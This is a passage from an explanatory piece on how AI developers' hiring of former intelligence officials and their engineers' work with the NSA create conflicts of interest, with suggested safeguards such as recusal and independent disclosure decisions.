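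The people who protect a company's systems from day to day may come from industry rather than government. Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's growing security team when Ladish described it in 2024, had come from Google. Ladish thought that governments had the best attackers but that many of the best defenders worked for technology companies. A developer might therefore do best to hire former officials to work on red teams and help it understand foreign states, and experienced industry engineers to build its defences.

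Former officials may also bring their old agencies' interests with them. They could favour contracts with former colleagues, or resist publishing a flaw that an agency would like to exploit. The yangbenwai book calls the appointments a pattern but says there was no conspiracy, and it offers no evidence that either man was acting for the NSA.

Employees have reason to care about their company's links to national-security agencies. After OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract in 2026, current and former staff publicly objected, as Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. That promise would still let the NSA test the models, but an official who moved between the agency and the company would have to keep testing separate from use.

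Engineers from AI companies also go to work at security agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times: NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) summarises a report, based on anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it use the company's Mythos model. It was not clear whether the agency was using the model to attack other countries' systems. Engineers who depend on an agency for interesting work could come to share its priorities even if they have never been officials.

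A company can reduce these conflicts without refusing to hire former officials. It could keep them out of decisions about contracts with their old agencies, publish their outside payments, and let someone with no such ties decide when to disclose a flaw. These rules would not expose a former official who was secretly still helping an agency. The company would need to monitor former officials for that, as it does everyone else with access to its secrets.
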